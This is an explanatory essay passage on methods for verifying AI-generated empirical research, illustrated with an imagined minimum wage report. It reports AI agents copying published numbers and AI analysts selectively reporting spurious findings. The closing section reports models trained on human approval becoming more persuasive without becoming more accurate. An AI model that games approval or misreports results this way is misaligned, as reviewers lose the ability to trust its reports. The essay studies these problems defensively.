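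No program can confirm in this way that a minimum wage reduced employment, because the claim depends on what would have happened without the law. Readers can still check parts of such a claim. Suppose a state with 100,000 restaurant jobs raised its minimum wage, and an AI analyst reported that the law raised restaurant pay by 5 percent and reduced restaurant employment by 2 percent (p = 0.04), an own-wage elasticity (OWE) of −0.4. Suppose also that the law actually had no effect on employment. The restaurants would have lost 2 percent of their jobs without it because fewer tourists came that year, and the AI's data contain nothing about tourism.

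Readers can check this report at five levels: the computation, the choice of analysis, the causal assumptions, the predictions and the overall verdict.

### Level 1: the computation

The most basic check is to run the AI's code again on the same data and see whether it produces the numbers in the report. To do this, readers need the data, the code, the software versions and the seeds, which are the starting numbers for any random steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that 83 percent of them release their code, but only 38 percent release seeds and records of the runs.

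AI agents can do much of this checking. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents using the data and code behind 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of 221 tasks right, including every task for 78 percent of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 percent right, including every task for 35.8 percent of the papers. For all but ten tasks, the researchers chose results they could reproduce themselves, so the scores measure the agents' skill rather than the quality of the papers.

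For the other ten tasks, data or code were missing, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents recognized this in all ten. When they could also read the published papers, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90 percent, because the agents tended to copy the published number. An agent that checks a result should therefore work without seeing it. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) sets a related rule that its agents may not choose an interpretation of a paper because it gives the estimate closest to the published one.

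*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which agents received the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers that people had already reproduced, but not the results or the original code. With the three best agents, 85 to 91 percent of the estimates had the same sign as the originals. Most of the errors came from papers that did not describe their methods fully. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 1,694 of 2,190 claims from 20 papers. Of the 420 claims it could not reproduce, 251 failed because of problems with the data and only 48 because of the agent's own errors.

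Code can also run without crashing and still compute the wrong thing. One manuscript in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) described 1,000 random repetitions of a test, but an AI reviewer read the code and found only 68 fixed ones. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers found programs that analyzed simulated data instead of the real data, an error the human reviewers had missed.

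Repeating an analysis with the same model may repeat its mistakes. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) compared analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a published study of eye patients. In six runs, the model made the same cutoff slightly too strict, which left out 184 of the 5,978 cases that belonged in one group. Anyone who compared only these six runs would have concluded that the group had 5,794 cases.

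In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to measure how many of them AI reviewers find. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes experiments in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but those experiments used different manuscripts. Litvak did not count false alarms, and the systems that found the most errors also tended to make the most comments.

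People did better in a direct comparison with older models. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, a 2025 working paper by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that worked without AI, with its help or under its lead. The paper reports that the teams without AI found the most major errors.

In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A reader of the imagined minimum wage report faces the same problem. The code reproduces the 2 percent job loss exactly, but the report does not mention how many other analyses the AI tried.

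### Level 2: the choice of analysis

Researchers proposed three ways to check for selective reporting in 2026. Miao and colleagues compare the reported result with the results of many other plausible analyses of the same data. They measure how unusual it is with the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

Suppose AI agents run 1,000 plausible analyses of the restaurant data, and 30 of them show a job loss of 2 percent or more. The m-value is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. It concerns other analyses of the same data, unlike a p-value, which concerns new data with the same analysis.

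Miao and colleagues applied this to the many-analyst study of immigration and support for welfare. For about $100, they collected 4,392 analyses that were produced by AI agents and passed an AI review. If the human teams had reported typical analyses, about 5 percent of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5 percent did, including 40 percent of their statistically significant results. This suggests selective reporting, but the results could also differ because the human teams used some methods that the agents did not.

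The m-value depends on which analyses are included in the comparison. Suppose 30 of 1,000 analyses find a job loss of 2 percent or more, which gives an m-value of 0.06. If someone adds 1,000 analyses by agents who expect large job losses, and 270 of these find such a loss, the total becomes 300 of 2,000 and the m-value rises to 0.30, although neither the report nor the data has changed. A low m-value also does not show that a result is wrong. If only 3 percent of agents notice that a comparison state changed its own law, their analyses are the best ones even though they are unusual.

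Gao and Xiao try to exclude bad analyses before anyone sees a result. One AI agent first reproduces the published estimate, and another lists the choices that the researchers could have made differently. A third rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid and decides how to calculate statistical significance. A fourth agent then runs a grid of specifications that combine the options, and a separate agent checks its code. Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The table shows how many of the 1,755 resulting estimates agreed with the published conclusions.

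| Paper | Same direction as published | Same direction and significant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% |
| B | 72% | 9% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% |
| E | 22% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% |
| F, secondary analysis | 68% | 20% |
| G | 95% | 17% |
| H | 77% | 0% |
| I | 64% | 10% |
| J | 93% | 47% |

The results usually kept their direction but often lost statistical significance. A single choice could strongly affect whether a conclusion survived. In one paper, the conclusion survived in 58 percent of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2 percent of those that used an alternative.

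A low percentage does not refute a paper, because valid analyses can miss a real effect by chance, as the diet reviews could. The grid also leaves out any option the agents did not think of. Balaji and colleagues point out that about a third of the 1,120 choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from AI analyses did not fit their list of categories.

Gunsilius and colleagues use their restarts of the AI on random subsets of the data to correct the p-value itself. If the AI chooses its original analysis again in a share a of the restarts where that gives at least as strong a result, and in a share b of those where the result is weaker, then

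corrected p = (p × a) ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Suppose the AI in the minimum wage example chooses its analysis in 60 percent of the restarts when the result is strong and in 20 percent when it is weaker. If the law has no effect and nothing else biases the estimate, a p-value of 0.04 means that about 40 of 1,000 datasets would show a result this strong by chance. The AI would report this analysis in 24 of those 40 datasets and in 192 of the other 960, for a total of 216. The corrected p-value is the share of those 216 datasets that show a result this strong, which is 24 ÷ 216, or 0.11, so the finding is no longer significant. If the AI had chosen the analysis equally often in both cases, the p-value would have stayed at 0.04.

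The correction raises the p-value in GPT-6-Luna's analysis of Card and Krueger's restaurant data from 0.025 to 0.043. The corrected value could be as high as 0.052 because the number of restarts was limited.

In simulated trials of a program with no effect, the correction reduced the share of significant findings from 98 to 5.1 percent. It also makes real effects harder to detect. When the researchers planted an effect that a test chosen in advance would detect 79 percent of the time, the corrected test detected an effect in only 49.5 percent of the datasets.

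The correction assumes that the AI describes its own analysis accurately, chooses that analysis often enough for the restarts to be informative, and responds to results in the small subsets much as it does in the full data. It also assumes that the user wrote the instructions before seeing any results, because restarting the AI cannot reveal that someone tried ten prompts and kept the best answer. Most importantly, it assumes that the p-value would have been valid if the AI had chosen the analysis in advance.

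The m-value and the correction test for different things and can lead to different conclusions. GPT-6-Luna's finding that people in countries with more immigrants are less supportive of help for the unemployed had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23. But the AI was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result was this strong as it was overall, so the correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

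None of the three methods can detect a bias that all plausible analyses share. Suppose the AI in the minimum wage example always chooses the same analysis, and every reasonable alternative also finds a job loss of about 2 percent. The m-value is then high, the whole grid supports the report, and the p-value needs no correction. But the number of tourists also fell, and no specification can adjust for that because nobody recorded it. Manski's bounds also rest on the fact that data cannot reveal an unobserved outcome without assumptions.

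### Level 3: the causal assumptions

Researchers can test how well an analyst handles confounding on a question that a randomized trial has already answered. They give the analyst data on people who were not randomized, withhold the trial's result, and then compare the analyst's estimate with that result.

In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested standard statistical methods against the results of an experiment. A 1970s job program had randomly assigned disadvantaged workers to subsidized work or to a control group. In a subset of the men that later researchers often used, the program raised annual earnings by $1,794. When men from a national survey replace the control group, the participants appear to earn $15,205 less, because most men in the survey had better jobs to begin with. LaLonde found that the methods of the time could not reliably correct for such differences.

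In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the trial's result by comparing participants with the survey members who most resembled them. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd showed in 2005 that this success depended heavily on which participants and variables the researchers included. Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu returned to the data in 2025 and found that modern methods give largely similar results if the two groups are similar enough to compare. But using the same methods, they also found an "effect" on earnings from before the program began, which the program could not have caused. Without the trial, agreement between methods would have been a poor reason to believe their results.

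Medical researchers have had more success with insurance records. In 2023 Shirley Wang and colleagues imitated 32 drug trials by applying each trial's rules to patients whose doctors had prescribed the same drugs. The correlation between their results and those of the trials was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, though they had not planned this comparison. Doctors often choose between two drugs for similar patients, which limits confounding, whereas people who eat butter may differ much more from people who avoid it.

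An AI analyst can take the same tests, provided the trial's result is not in its training data. Otherwise it may recall the answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, sometimes recognized Card and Krueger's study.

When no trial exists, researchers can use a negative control, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. In a 2006 study of people over 65, Lisa Jackson and colleagues found that those vaccinated against flu had 0.56 times the death rate of unvaccinated people during the flu season. Before the season, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent, the ratio was 0.39, so the vaccinated people had evidently been healthier to begin with.

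The test works only if the confounder also affects the control outcome. In the minimum wage example, the AI might check office jobs that pay $30 an hour, find no change and conclude that the state's economy was normal. Airline passenger numbers would have shown the fall in tourism, but the AI would have checked them only if it had already thought of tourism.

Such tests can overturn a conclusion that passes at Level 2. In Gao and Xiao's paper J, 91 specifications supported the published result. When the agents tested those specifications on an outcome from before the treatment, only one passed.

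Researchers can also plant an effect in artificial data. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job program that raised employment by 6.2 percentage points and asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding. In 12 of 99 datasets, it reported an effect on an outcome that the program had not changed. When the planted effect was 9.6 points, it did so only once. The simulation assigned people to the program at random, so it tests whether an AI selects false results, but not whether it can handle confounding.

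Researchers could test whether an AI handles confounding by taking real employment data from years without a minimum wage increase, inventing an increase in some states and removing 2 percent of the restaurant jobs there. But choosing those states at random would make the test too easy, because real legislatures do not act at random. If researchers instead chose states with booming economies, they would be testing whether the AI can handle that source of confounding, which may not be the one that matters in real data.

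An AI's success on questions with known answers may not carry over to contested ones. Suppose an AI recovers the results of 18 out of 20 trials. Its chance of being right about minimum wages is 90 percent only if that question is as difficult as the trials were, and nobody can measure its difficulty without knowing the answer. Contested questions may also be harder, because researchers often can't run trials on them. They can't randomize state minimum wages or forty years of diet, for example. Failure is more informative, because an AI that can't recover known effects is unlikely to be reliable on questions where the effect is unknown.

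### Level 4: the predictions

An AI can also publish forecasts before a law takes effect or trial results come out, so it can't have memorized the answer or adjusted its method after seeing the data.

AI systems have become good forecasters. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

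An AI system could forecast restaurant jobs in the example state well without understanding how a law affects employment.

| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs expected without the law | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| Expected effect of the law | −2,000 | 0 |
| Forecast | 98,000 | 98,000 |

The state later counts 98,000 restaurant jobs, exactly as both AIs forecast. Only the second AI was right about the law's effect, but the count can't confirm that, because nobody can count the jobs that would have existed without the law.

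Forecasts for many states would help somewhat. Suppose the systems forecast employment with typical errors of 3 percentage points, and one estimates that minimum wage increases eliminate 2 percent of jobs while the other estimates that they eliminate none. Telling which is right would take about 18 increases by the 80 percent power rule from the diet trials, or about 87 if the disputed effect were 0.9 percent. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to one another and to the laws. If states tend to raise their minimum wages during booms, an AI that has learned this pattern will forecast well even if its estimate of the effect is wrong.

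Forecasting a randomized trial is a better test, because the difference between the groups estimates the causal effect. An AI that repeatedly predicted the results of new diet trials would deserve more trust about diets. But those trials would mostly measure cholesterol or weight over months, since nobody is running the large trial that would measure heart attacks.

AI systems could also forecast what a study design will find, such as the difference between two bordering counties. This would test whether they can predict economists' estimates. If the design is biased, the most accurate forecasts would include that bias.

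### Level 5: the verdict

People who cannot settle a question by these checks usually rely on expert judgment, which is useful but far from proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that when replication projects tested results that peer reviewers had approved, only 36 percent held up in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics.

Errors can escape experts even in mathematical work, where anyone can check each step. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI models could find errors in four published economic theory papers. One of the papers, from 1985, was not corrected until May 2026. The models, including ChatGPT Pro, found none of the true errors without substantial human guidance. The economist who ran the test warns that someone skimming the conversations with the models might think the strongest one would have succeeded alone.

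Judging empirical research is harder still, because a valid argument may rest on a false assumption. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two research proposals on AI safety. The best model agreed with experts on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With so few pairs, the 95 percent interval for the model runs from about 50 to 70 percent, so it may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The test measures agreement with experts, who can also be wrong.

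Agreement between AI models is weak evidence too, because models that learned from the same literature may all repeat its biases.

Another idea is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they had not read. They were right 88 percent of the time after reading a debate between AI models, compared with 60 percent without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

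Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People judged the claims 4 to 10 percentage points more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue than after talking with one. Debate helped most among people who began with mainstream views, but it also helped skeptics. The claims were controversial among the public, but the researchers could score people's judgments because they had reliable answers.

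A debate about saturated fat would have no such answers. It could still expose a misquoted study or a calculation error, because the judge can check those. But if the dispute is about how many jobs a state would have had without a law, neither debater can produce that number. In the minimum wage example, the debater defending the law might suggest a fall in tourism as another explanation, which would be useful if someone looked for the data. Without the data, the judge can only decide which explanation sounds more plausible.

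### Training on approval

Developers often train AI models by rewarding answers that human reviewers approve. This can make a model more accurate, or only more convincing. Suppose half of a model's conclusions are correct, and reviewers approve 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60 percent. If training makes the model more persuasive but no more accurate, reviewers might then approve 90 percent of the correct conclusions and 70 percent of the wrong ones, which would raise the overall rate to 80 percent.

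In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made it better at convincing people that its answers were right, but not better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming problems. The researchers could measure this because they knew the correct answers. On contested questions, such as the effects of minimum wages or saturated fat, developers have no agreed answers to check against, so they would see only the rise in approval and might mistake it for progress.

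Such training could have this result, but it is not certain to. Reviewers who rerun code, demand negative controls and look for missing data reward better analysis as well as better writing. Training can also use tasks with known answers, though it is uncertain how far skills learned this way carry over to open questions.

### Asking AI for better tests

AI may help more by finding new evidence than by judging existing evidence. To study California's $20 fast-food wage, an AI could propose comparing chains just above the law's threshold of 60 locations with chains just below it. In the same city, a fall in tourism or an immigration raid should affect both kinds of chain about equally. Few chains are close to 60 locations, and workers can move between chains, but economists could judge these problems without trusting the AI that proposed the comparison.

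AI could also search for lost data, such as the missing autopsy files from the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, by reading scanned records from many archives far faster than people can. A recovered file is evidence that anyone can inspect, whether a person or an AI found it. Before opponents agree on a test, as in an adversarial collaboration, they could also use AI to find where their predictions differ most.

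*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Rerunning code is a verifiable task, and AI does it well. Deciding whether Idaho shows what would have happened in California is open-ended. A better test can turn part of an open question into a verifiable one, as the antibiotic trials did for ulcers.
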